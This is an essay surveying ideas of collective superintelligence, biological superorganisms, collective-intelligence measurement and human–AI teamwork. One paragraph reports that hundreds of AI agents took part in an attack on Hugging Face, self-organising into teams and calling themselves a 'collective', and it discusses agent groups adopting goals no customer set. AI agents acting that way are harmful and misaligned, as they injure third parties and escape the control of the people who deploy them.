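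The hypothesis also depends on no single model reaching AGI first. The financial report example shows how one could, since a general model that can search and run code can now do the work of all four agents. Genewein and colleagues add that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the "specialists" may be one general model with different instructions. They say these groups' gains often come from working in parallel.

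### Superintelligence as a group

The patchwork hypothesis starts with agents below human level, while *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, considers what could happen after AGI exists. The paper, by Genewein and colleagues, uses "AGI" to mean a system about as capable as a typical person. To count as artificial superintelligence, or ASI, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

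One paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power, new methods, AI that improves AI, and many AGI agents forming a group. Human organisations need layers of management partly because a chief executive can't talk to fifty thousand employees, but an AI chief executive almost could. Instances of a model can also copy their memories to each other without loss. The group might instead work like a market, using prices to coordinate agents that differ widely.

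Genewein and colleagues suggest that such a group could have beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members, an idea they take from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A company can similarly go ahead with a merger that its board has approved but most of its employees oppose.

However, their definition of ASI doesn't settle whether the group is one agent or many. They set the bar at the performance of large groups of experts specifically to avoid distinguishing individuals from collectives. A million instances could therefore count as a superintelligence without sharing any aim beyond the task at hand. To show that they formed one agent, someone would need evidence that the group kept its own goals, for example when its members changed or when their individual instructions conflicted with those goals.

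The claim about ability is easier to test. Researchers could compare a group's answer with the best answer from the same agents working separately. If large groups did no better on many kinds of problems, their organisation would be adding nothing beyond the computing power they used. Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question how much groups of similar agents can gain from working together.

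### Intelligence that grows like a city

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the most direct case against one giant mind, although they expect intelligence to grow enormously. They argue that intelligence has always been social. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for instance, could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. Evans et al. expect the next step to come from billions of people and even more AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city" and not as a single mind.

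They also have evidence from inside AI models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, these steps often resemble a debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. The researchers deliberately encouraged this pattern and concluded from the results that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common.

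This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but the argument took place inside one model. If a model can supply its own critics, there is less need to connect it to other agents. The experiment therefore supports a social view of thinking more than a forecast about networks. The social view would look doubtful if researchers suppressed the debates, let the models write just as much, and found them equally accurate.

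Comparing linked AI systems to a city doesn't rule out larger agents. Evans and colleagues note that companies and states already act collectively in ways that no member fully controls. They want institutions in which AI systems with different roles check each other, as judges and attorneys do in a courtroom. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) restates the forecast in terms of AGI, which it says may arrive through societies of agents with greater combined abilities than any one model. On this view, a network can become far more intelligent than its members while they continue to disagree about what it should do.

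### Many services and no single agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, went further and questioned whether advanced AI had to be an agent. He argued that researchers had pictured superintelligence as a mind with goals because they had borrowed an idealised model of human decision-makers. He preferred to focus on what AI systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. In a talk of the same name, he explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" corresponds to "general" in AGI. Such a system would produce agents, among other things, but need not be an agent itself.

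A large city offers nearly every skill, because its residents include translators, surgeons and people who can repair violins. That doesn't mean the city has aims of its own. Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner, and their network of specialists looks much like his. But they think some groups of agents could act as coherent entities with their own aims, whereas in Drexler's account general ability doesn't require this.

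In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model still fitted reality quite well after four years, although he hadn't anticipated language models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that his report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many uses, and so gave the impression that someone would train a separate model for each task. Services that look separate to customers may now share one model, and a fault in it could affect all of them at once. They would still be separate services in Drexler's sense if each did only what its customer asked.

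Agents don't always behave this way. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, reported in July 2026. They divided themselves into teams without being told to, and called themselves a "collective". OpenAI had sometimes trained its models to pursue objectives together, so the teamwork had a known source. A group that carries out one attack is also very different from a lasting agent that spans the internet. Such a group would be much stronger evidence against Drexler's account if it stayed together after its task was over, took on goals that no customer had set, and recruited other companies' services.

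## What makes a group of organisms a single organism

Biologists have never settled when a group of organisms, such as a hive of bees, counts as one organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*, the historians Scott Lidgard and Lynne Nyhart reviewed two hundred years of literature and found 23 criteria for an individual or an organism. The same question would arise for a group of AI agents that stayed together and took on its own goals.

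The meaning of "superorganism" has shifted. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, trace the word to Wheeler, who used it in 1911 for insect colonies with physically distinct castes. Later biologists extended it to any group for which natural selection between groups outweighs selection within the group. Twyman and Gardner find this confusing, and the newer sense is looser, because members of such a group could still compete with each other quite a lot. Biologists also disagree about how fully the members of a superorganism must work for the group.

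### Why a worker bee helps her queen

A worker honeybee spends her life raising the queen's young and almost never has any of her own. Natural selection should remove genes for this behaviour unless the helper's relatives carry them too. W. D. Hamilton worked out when such genes spread, and West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) give his rule in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* as

rB > C

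C is how much reproduction the helper loses by helping, and B is how much the recipient gains. r is their relatedness, roughly the share of the helper's genes that the recipient also carries through common descent.

A male bee hatches from an unfertilised egg, so he has no father and only one set of genes, and he passes the whole set to every daughter. Two sisters with the same father share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from their mother, so their relatedness is r = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A brother has only their mother's genes, so their relatedness to him is r = 1/4. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, and a worker's relatedness to her own son would be r = 1/2.

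Suppose a worker gives up one son to help the queen. If the queen has mated once and raises as many daughters as sons, the worker's average relatedness to her siblings is (3/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/2, the same as to the lost son. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* argues that even a tiny gain in the colony's output would then favour helping.

But honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. If a queen mates with ten, two of her workers share a father only one time in ten, and the average relatedness (r) between sisters falls to 1/4 + 1/20 = 0.3. The average sibling now has r = 0.275, so the colony must raise about 1.8 extra siblings to make up for each son a worker gives up. Twyman and Gardner note that permanent worker castes seem to have evolved only where queens mated once. In some of these species, queens began mating with more males after workers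 could no longer found their own colonies.

### Workers that police each other

Low relatedness gives workers a reason to cheat. In a hive with ten fathers, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son, 0.25 to her brother, and only 0.15 to another worker's son. She would pass on the most genes by laying eggs herself and destroying other workers' eggs.

Honeybee workers destroy male eggs laid by other workers, usually by eating them, which biologists call worker policing. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, showed experimentally that workers discriminate strongly against these eggs. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used differences in an enzyme to identify worker-laid eggs in four hives, and estimated that workers had laid 7 per cent of the male eggs. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Roughly one worker in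 ten thousand was laying, or three or four in a full hive.

Policing also causes the colony fairly small losses. In *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, workers mistakenly removed 9.6 per cent of the queen's male eggs over two days, but she replaced most of them within three days.

Biologists disagree about why policing evolved. If relatedness explains it, workers should police most where queens mate with several males. But egg-laying by workers may also waste effort, in which case policing helps the colony however closely its workers are related. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes a survey of 50 species by Rob Hammond and Laurent Keller, who found that queens produced most males whatever the relatedness among workers. *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006) reports that Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks responded with a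 survey of 90 species, which found that colonies reared workers' sons a hundred times less often where queens mated with several males. The larger survey makes relatedness hard to dismiss, but both explanations could be right, since a worker can benefit from a more efficient colony as well as from closer relatives.

On either explanation, the peace in a hive depends partly on force, because a few workers keep trying to reproduce and the others stop them.

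### Three tests for an organism

The simplest test is based only on how the parts behave. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, Queller and Strassmann (2016) define an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate a lot and have very little conflict. They measure cooperation and conflict on separate scales because parts can fail to cooperate without being in conflict. Cattle egrets and the buffalo they follow have little of either, while lions and gazelles have a lot of conflict and no cooperation. Bean plants and the bacteria in their roots cooperate closely but also have serious conflicts, so Queller and Strassmann call them a society, not an organism.

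Queller and Strassmann consider actual conflict, not potential conflict, so a hive can count as an organism even though its workers' interests differ. Their earlier survey, *Beyond society* (2009), concludes that many familiar features of organisms are not essential. The parts need not touch, share most of their genes or even belong to the same species.

Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, ask for more. They want to know when natural selection designs a group as a unit, and they start from an equation by George Price:

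change in a gene's frequency = selection between groups + selection within groups

Selection between groups is not enough to make a group well designed, because selection within groups can outweigh it. For example, a gene might make worker bees lay more eggs. Hives with many such workers do worse, so selection between hives makes the gene rarer. Inside each hive, the workers that lay have more sons than those that don't, so selection within hives makes it more common. If the second effect is larger, the gene spreads and hives get worse at surviving.

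Gardner and Grafen conclude that a group is adapted as a unit only if selection within it has stopped. This happens if the members are clones, which leaves no genetic differences to select, or if the group suppresses competition so completely that every member has the same expected reproductive success. They looked for six mathematical links between natural selection and the picture of a group as an agent maximising its own reproduction. All six hold for clones, four hold for groups with fully suppressed competition, and none holds for any other group. With suppressed competition, the other two links can fail because the genes for a better possible form of the group may never come together in one group.

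The original model had no separate class for queens. Twyman and Gardner added one queen and a sterile workforce, and found that all six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both control the colony. The links all fail if workers can lay eggs or the colony has several queens. They acknowledge that few real colonies have strictly one queen and sterile workers.

The major-transitions test concerns the moments in evolution when separate organisms became parts of a new one, as cells did in the first animals. West and colleagues require that the parts have lost the ability to reproduce except as members of the larger unit, and that they have so little conflict that the unit behaves like a single individual. The test is stricter than Turchin's metasystem transition, which doesn't require the parts to stop reproducing independently.

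### Bees, slime moulds and lichens

The tests agree fairly well on bees but not on slime moulds or lichens:

| | Cooperation and conflict | Group adaptation | Major transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | passes | nearly passes | passes |
| Slime mould | passes | passes only if clonal | fails |
| Lichen | passes | outside the model | often fails |

A hive doesn't strictly meet Gardner and Grafen's condition, because a few workers' sons survive. But no real species has zero selection within groups, and they think policing brings honeybees close enough that one can explain most of a colony's traits by what is good for the colony. They deny, however, that policing itself evolved for the colony's good. They consider it a cause of the superorganism rather than one of its adaptations, because a hive becomes a superorganism only once policing is in place.

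The cellular slime mould *Dictyostelium* spends most of its life as separate amoebae. When conditions are harsh, thousands of them gather into a stalk with spores on top, which helps some of them reach a better place. According to *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a news release from Rice University, Queller and Strassmann rate it highly for cooperation and low conflict. By West and colleagues' definition, it fails both conditions, because the amoebae can reproduce alone for many generations and the group has enough conflict for cheats to evolve. The two groups of researchers disagree partly about how much conflict is too much, and neither definition sets a numerical limit. They also disagree in principle about independence, because Queller and Strassmann don't require the parts to be inseparable.

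A lichen is a fungus living with algae or photosynthetic bacteria. In *What is an organism?*, a set of lecture slides, Queller and Strassmann use lichens to show that an organism can contain more than one species and need not grow from a single cell. But some of the algae can also live without a fungus, so lichens that contain them fail the major-transitions test. Gardner and Grafen's model doesn't apply to lichens because it covers only groups of a single species.

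These results suggest that asking whether a group is an organism is often too blunt. *Contextual organismality* cites Ratnieks and Reeve's warning against using "superorganism" as an all-or-nothing label. A hive is close to a single organism when it defends itself or looks for a nest, but less so when its workers lay eggs. It makes sense to judge human groups one activity at a time too, since they may be united in one and divided in another.

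### Society as a self-producing network

Heylighen's argument that global society is alive starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, rather than from selection or conflict. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed this concept to describe living cells. A cell is a network of chemical processes that keeps making the molecules the network needs. Heylighen argues that society likewise keeps producing the people and artefacts it needs. People use tools to make more tools, and they use houses, food and medicine to raise more people.

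He then identifies society's organs. Drawing on the systems theorist James Grier Miller, he describes a metabolism in which mines and harvests take in material, refineries digest it, transport networks circulate it and sewers carry away the waste. Computers and communication networks make up the nervous system. These analogies add little to the argument, because a sewer would resemble a bowel even if society were not alive. The argument therefore has to rest on self-production.

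The usual idea of an organism raises two objections to calling a society one. First, societies rarely reproduce. Heylighen replies that a person without children is still alive, and suggests that Britain's colonies were offspring of a sort, like the shoots of a vine that grow their own roots. Second, Maturana and Varela required a living system to make its own boundary. Heylighen answers that society can use the atmosphere and the earth's crust as its boundary, much as a hermit crab uses a shell it didn't grow.

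A more serious problem is that too many things seem to qualify as organisms if self-production is the test. A farming village raises its own children and builds its own houses, and a rainforest produces its own trees and soil. Heylighen replies that a living system must be closed, meaning that all its components come from within it. This requirement rules out everything smaller than global society, since a village imports ploughs, a country imports machines and ideas, and a corporation hires people it didn't raise.

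A strict requirement of self-production excludes the village, but it also excludes animals, which can't make all their own vitamins and have to get them from other organisms. Heylighen recognises this and allows degrees of self-production, but then the village and the country count as slightly alive. Global society isn't fully closed either, since it depends on wild plants for oxygen and burns fuels that ancient plants produced. If closure is what matters, the whole biosphere is a better candidate for a single organism than humanity and its machines.

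Self-production also doesn't rule out conflict between the parts. Two countries at war can, between them, raise all the soldiers and make all the shells they use against each other, so their combined economy would be producing its own components. Queller and Strassmann exclude such cases by requiring the parts to work together. The malaria parasite and its host interact constantly, but few biologists would call them one organism, because each has evolved to work against the other.

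### Firms, states and the worldwide network

Firms are highly cooperative. Thousands of employees may build an aircraft that none of them could build alone. But they also compete for promotion, argue about pay and leave for rivals, and a firm that tried to stop all this would soon have trouble hiring. Firms therefore belong with the societies on Queller and Strassmann's chart. Queller and Strassmann put human cities there because a city needs a great deal of cooperation but is "far too full of conflicts". States also combine cooperation with conflict, on a larger scale, and the worldwide network adds wars between states.

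In *The social organism* (2010), Strassmann and Queller later added another condition, that the parts must not belong to any larger unit that is just as unified. The worldwide network meets this condition because no larger human group exists. Whether a firm or a state meets it depends on the case. During a war, for example, a munitions company may be less unified than the country it supplies.

Gardner and Grafen's test is even harder to pass, because it requires that a group's members be clones or that competition among them be completely suppressed. The people in a firm, a state or the whole world are not clones. (Instances of one AI model come closer, but they are only some of the network's parts.) To suppress competition completely, a state would have to give all citizens the same expected number of surviving children. Heylighen compares police and courts to an immune system, but they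 punish theft and violence and leave people free to have families and compete for jobs, so they don't suppress competition as policing bees do.

Price's equation applies to ideas and habits as well as genes, which matters because human groups may now evolve mainly through ideas and habits. If salespeople win promotion by selling customers insurance they don't need, the habit spreads within the firm, even if firms full of such salespeople eventually lose their customers. To pass the cultural version of the test, a firm would have to stop its staff from gaining by anything that harms the firm. Some firms try, for example with shared bonuses, but none succeeds completely.

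West and colleagues conclude that humans meet neither of their conditions. People can have children without belonging to a particular firm or state, and their conflicts are far from negligible. The machines in the worldwide network are more dependent than the people, because a server can't make another server without factories and engineers.

*Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) makes the best case for a different conclusion. Carmel found that the largest societies grew from hundreds of people to over a billion in the past 12,000 years. Hunter-gatherers had perhaps two to four distinct roles, while a modern American list contains 5,412 occupations. A few hunter-gatherers could survive without their band, but a few accountants and dentists probably could not survive if they cut all contact with everyone else. Carmel argues that members of society have been almost inseparable from it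 since the first Mesopotamian cities, and proposes that humanity is going through a transition like those that produced animals and insect colonies.

People do depend more on society than they used to, but on society in general rather than on a particular one. A Portuguese dentist can move to Canada, work there and raise a family, whereas a liver cell can't move to another animal and a worker bee can't found a hive. Carmel also acknowledges that people belong to several overlapping groups, and that human societies have no reproductive caste, which was the first division of labour to appear in insect colonies and early multicellular organisms. Even societies of over a billion people haven't developed one. Carmel thinks a cultural transition doesn't need one, since behaviour can change without anyone giving up children. That may be right, but a reproductive caste also gives worker bees a lasting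 stake in the colony's success. Human societies need some other mechanism to align people's interests, and Carmel doesn't identify one.

One test Carmel proposes is whether the state wins a growing share of its legal disputes with individuals. Even if it did, this would be weak evidence, because a dictatorship can win every case if its judges are afraid, while its citizens' interests remain just as opposed to the government's.

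### A population of one

Unlike firms and states, the worldwide network has never had rivals. Selection between groups depends on differences between groups, so with only one group, the between-group term in Price's equation is zero and all selection takes place inside the group. Natural selection among global brains therefore can't have shaped this one.

Whether a group has rivals may matter very little for deciding if it is an organism, though it may matter more for other questions. Suppose a disease killed every honeybee colony except one. The last colony would have no rivals, but its workers would still feed larvae and eat each other's eggs, and it would be strange to say it was no longer an organism. Queller and Strassmann's definition would still count it as one, because the definition depends on how the parts behave, not on how they came to behave that way. If conflict among people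 and machines almost disappeared, the worldwide network could meet this definition without ever having had a competitor.

The lack of rivals matters much more for explaining why the parts would serve the whole. The last hive would be orderly because, over millions of years, better-organised colonies left more descendants. States and firms have competed too, and Carmel notes that stronger societies absorbed weaker ones. But this competition favours whatever helps one state or firm against the others. Armies and trade secrets, for example, make individual members of the worldwide network more effective but leave the network more divided.

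Learning and deliberate design can also produce useful order without selection. Bollen and Heylighen's web improved its links by learning from its readers, without competing against other webs, and people design institutions such as the rules that let aircraft cross borders safely. Gardner and Grafen would not count such improvements as group adaptations, even if they help the network work better. Without selection, though, there is less reason to assume beforehand that a part serves the whole. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar gland in a worker bee can reasonably guess that it does something for the colony, but someone who finds an unfamiliar trading program on the internet has no similar reason to think that it does anything for the world.

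## Measuring collective intelligence in human and mixed groups

A network could be too full of conflict to count as an organism and still be good at solving problems. Whether it is good at solving them depends partly on what "collective intelligence" means, because researchers use the phrase for at least three things. A crowd's average guess can be more accurate than most of its members' guesses. A team can divide up a job that no member could do alone. A group may also have a general ability, so that if it does well at one task, it tends to do well at others. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) warns that people often confuse the first with what collaborating groups achieve. This is a serious mistake because more contact between members usually helps a team but can make a crowd's average much less accurate.

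### Averaging and dividing work

Suppose a thousand people guess how many beans are in a jar. Some guess too high and others too low, so many of the errors cancel out in the average. How many cancel depends on how far people make the same mistakes. Let s² be the variance of one guess, N the number of guesses, and r the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², so

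variance of the average = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance falls to s²/1000. If r is 0.25, it falls only to s²(0.25 + 0.75/1000), or about 0.251s². Four independent guesses would do as well, since their average has a variance of s²/4. Another million people would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below rs². Averaging also won't correct a bias that everyone shares, as when thick glass makes the jar look fuller to everybody.

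The formula also shows how connection can make a crowd's average less accurate even when it improves nearly everyone's guess. Suppose 100 people guess separately, with a typical error of 200 beans each. The average will typically be off by 200/√100 = 20 beans. Suppose instead that a few confident people guess aloud first and the rest adjust towards them. The typical person's error might fall to 100 beans, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average will typically be off by about 51 beans.

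The harm in this example comes from uneven influence. If everyone had moved equally far towards the crowd's average, the average would have stayed the same. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on networks of people and AI, describes a similar, well-replicated result: connected groups reliably reach a consensus, but it is accurate only if influence is spread widely enough. The review also cites experiments by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in which people saw one another's estimates. The range of opinion narrowed, the group's error grew, and people became overconfident.

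Correlated errors matter less when people divide work, because each person is answering a different question. A plumber and an electrician need to talk to each other about where the bathroom goes rather than form independent opinions. But talking takes time, and Hemmatian and colleagues report that adding members brings diminishing gains, which can turn into losses as coordination gets harder and each person feels less responsible.

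How much a group should talk also depends on the problem. Densely connected groups do best on easy problems, such as finding a loose wire, because a good solution spreads quickly. Sparser networks do better on hard problems with many tempting dead ends, because their members don't all settle on the first decent answer. Ten engineers designing a new engine, for example, may do better to work apart for a month.

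### A general ability of groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups to look for the same pattern. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which they called c, explained 43 per cent of the variance in scores, and the next factor explained 18 per cent. In a second study of 152 groups, the figures were 44 and 20 per cent.

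The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. With five tasks, the first factor would explain 20 per cent of the variance even if the tasks were uncorrelated. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.28, which raises that share to about (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5 = 42 per cent.

The checkers game is better evidence, because it wasn't one of the tasks used to calculate c. The correlation with checkers performance was 0.52 for a group's c but only 0.18 for its members' average intelligence, a figure that could be due to chance. Across both studies, c had a correlation of 0.15 with average intelligence and 0.26 with social sensitivity, which was measured by asking people to read emotions from pictures of eyes. Groups had a lower c when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women had a higher c, apparently because the women did better on the social sensitivity test.

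Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined data from six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups hadn't tried very hard. Low effort lowers a group's scores on every task, so scores can correlate across tasks even if no general ability connects them.

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, made a different objection, that c is mostly the members' own intelligence. *High-performing teams*, a later attempt to replicate c, quotes their estimate that average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Woolley and colleagues' correlation of 0.15 implies a figure of about 2 per cent. The gap suggests that at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. Bates and Gupta's three studies were small, with 26 to 40 groups each.

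Small studies are a problem on both sides of the debate. In *g versus c* (2021), Rowe, Hattie and Hester found that about 80 per cent of the studies they reviewed were too small to detect the main correlations reliably. Combining eight samples, they estimated a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on later tasks, half the correlation originally reported for checkers. They also found that every attempt by Woolley's associates to reproduce c had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part.

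*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) responded to these criticisms by combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, c, that predicted performance on other tasks. The best predictor of c was how the group worked together, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. This gives individual skill a larger role than the 2010 paper did. The study largely answers the worry about small samples, but not the one about independence, since Woolley and her co-author Thomas Malone were both on the team. Groups probably do differ in a moderately general ability, but it is much less certain that this ability has little to do with how clever the members are.

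Even if c were well established, it would compare groups only with other groups, not with their own members. A group could have the highest c in the study and still play worse checkers than its best player would have alone.

### Groups that include AI

Researchers who study people working with AI distinguish augmentation, where people do better with AI than without it, from synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone.

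Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this can happen:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
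| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This fits the overall finding that combinations outperformed the better partner by 0.46 when the people were stronger and underperformed it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

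If they are right, synergy of this kind should get rarer as AI improves. The newest evidence is at least consistent with that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a review that AI agents keep up to date. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. Without the outlying experiments, that shortfall was 0.20.

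The comparison is a little harsh on the combination, which has to beat the higher-scoring partner even if that partner's score was partly luck. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably lags behind the best current models.

People and AI share work in very different ways, which the average does not show. In the 2026 data, combinations did better when the people and the AI took different parts of a task, although this was an exploratory result. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition in which the successful entries left routine coding to AI, while people chose the approach and interpreted the results. It concludes that this kind of collaboration beat people or AI working alone, but the ablest entrants may also have been the best at organising their work. Practice could also help. *Human learning is an understudied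 but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found tentative signs of more synergy when participants learned whether their answers were right.

Larger teams are harder to coordinate. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions with simulated people and found that extra collaborators could lower performance if their work wasn't organised. A shared memory and a rule requiring a particular member to approve certain actions improved the results. Real teams may behave differently, since simulated people don't get tired or resent asking for approval. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites mixed evidence. Teams with AI did best in a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, but other research found that adding AI to teams often reduced communication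 and trust.

The dispute about IQ and c has a counterpart for machines. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 18 models on 240 teamwork tasks, and the best got 82.2 out of 100. General capability explained much of the score, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points. In most failures, the model noticed the problem but didn't act on it. Nobody has yet tested whether the score predicts how much a model adds to a team on other tasks, as c predicted how well groups played checkers.

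### Memory, attention and reasoning

Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed data from 22 studies and found three narrower abilities beneath the general factor: a group's memory, attention and reasoning. Hemmatian and colleagues use the same three to compare people with AI:

| | People | AI | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Limited, but rich in context | Vast and fast, but sometimes false or out of date | AI stores and finds information, people judge its relevance |
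| Attention | Narrow and easily tired, but good at noticing the unexpected | Tireless, but prone to false alarms | AI filters, people set priorities |
| Reasoning | Slow and prone to bias, but better at causes and ethics | Fast, but can be confidently wrong | AI proposes and checks, people answer for the result |

The last row is the most likely to become outdated as models improve. The slow link between people and machines may last longer. Suppose fifty AI agents each write one report an hour, and one editor can check five an hour. Every hour, forty-five reports will go out unchecked or pile up, and better agents won't help unless their reports need less checking. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that this link will limit many mixed networks, and they present several of their other claims about such networks as conjectures too.

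They also report that a few well-placed AI agents can help a human group coordinate, but that trust and shared understanding decline when people become the minority. The clearest success they cite is in medicine, where groups of people and AI diagnosed written cases more accurately than either did alone. This worked because people and AI made different mistakes, which keeps r low. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) also includes the correlation between human and machine errors in its model of when such teams can succeed.

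### Whether shared models make ideas more alike

Those gains would shrink if people all used the same few models and so began to make the same mistakes as the AI or one another. The best-known evidence is an experiment on creative work by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), which both *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* and Hemmatian and colleagues cite. AI help improved what individuals produced but made their work more alike. This resembles the jar of beans, where each guess improved but the crowd lost information. A publisher who wants twenty different stories may therefore be worse off with such help, even though it benefits a publisher who wants one good story.

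AI doesn't always reduce variety, however. Hemmatian and colleagues describe a study by Shiiku and colleagues (2025) in which people and AI built on earlier work over many rounds. The AI-only groups began with more varied output but became less varied over time, partly because AI agents tend to conform. The mixed groups eventually overtook them and stayed varied the longest, as people kept adding new ideas while the AI preserved continuity with earlier work.

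The two results are compatible. People who ask a model for an idea and write it up may all produce similar work, while people who change what the model offers can add variety. We don't know which habit is more common outside the laboratory, and neither experiment shows that whole populations now think more alike. To find out, researchers could give a random half of a large group of schools access to AI for a year, then compare how varied the essays from the two groups are when pupils write without it.

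### One planet and nothing to compare it with

The general factor can't be measured for the whole planet, because it is a pattern across many groups and there is only one planet. Treating each year as a separate group wouldn't solve this, because vaccines, weather forecasts and computer chips have all improved as the world has grown richer. Their progress would be correlated even if no general ability linked them. Comparing countries would avoid some of this problem, but the result would describe countries rather than the planet as a whole.

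Averaging is easier to study at this scale. A researcher could ask a random sample of the world's people many questions with known answers and calculate r from their errors. This would show how much independent judgement the world contains, but not whether anyone uses it, and on most questions nobody collects the world's guesses.

Another possibility is an absolute score. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023) describes a measure that rates a group by its average reward across a set of test environments, so in principle it can score a group without comparing it to another. To apply the measure to the whole planet, somebody would have to decide what counts as a reward, which is difficult because the same development, such as a cheap new missile, can benefit one country and endanger its neighbour.

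A network's activity and connectedness are easier to measure than its performance on tasks. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* applies a measure of how far a system's parts work as a whole, and its first study used 68 groups of four whose performance on various tasks was already known. Without such performance data, a high score for the planet would show only that its parts interact a lot. For the same reason, *Superminds Test* (2026) argues that researchers should give a society structured tasks rather than infer its intelligence from visible activity.

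Some tasks allow a fair test. Researchers can measure how quickly the world detects new diseases, for example, by counting the days between the first known case and the first public warning. If that time kept falling, even for diseases that were equally hard to spot, the network would be getting better at detecting outbreaks, though it might still be getting worse at agreeing on what to do about them.

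## What groups of AI agents achieve together

Groups of AI agents are much easier to test than a whole planet, because researchers can run the same agents together and then apart. But a group may only do sooner what one agent would have done anyway, like the ten painters who finish a house in a day. *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a review of the field, therefore defines emergent collective intelligence as new abilities that no single agent can achieve.

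### How much speed extra agents buy

Economists have a parameter for how much people get in each other's way when they work on the same task. Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative has applied it to AI agents. If N agents share a task, their speed compared with one agent is roughly

speed = N^λ

When λ is 1, agents don't slow each other down, so ten work ten times as fast as one, and when λ is 0, extra agents don't help. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which is close to economists' estimates for human teams. The four agents in his other analysis, which finished in half the time but used twice as much text, had a λ of 0.5.

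| λ | Speed of 10 agents | Speed of 10,000 agents | Efficiency of each of the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times one agent | 100 times | 1% |
| 0.6 | 4 times | about 250 times | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | about 630 times | 6.3% |
| 1 | 10 times | 10,000 times | 100% |

At a λ of 0.6, 10,000 agents work about 250 times as fast as one, but the job takes 40 times as much computing. To finish in a tenth of the time one agent takes, a user would need about 46 agents and 4.6 times the computing.

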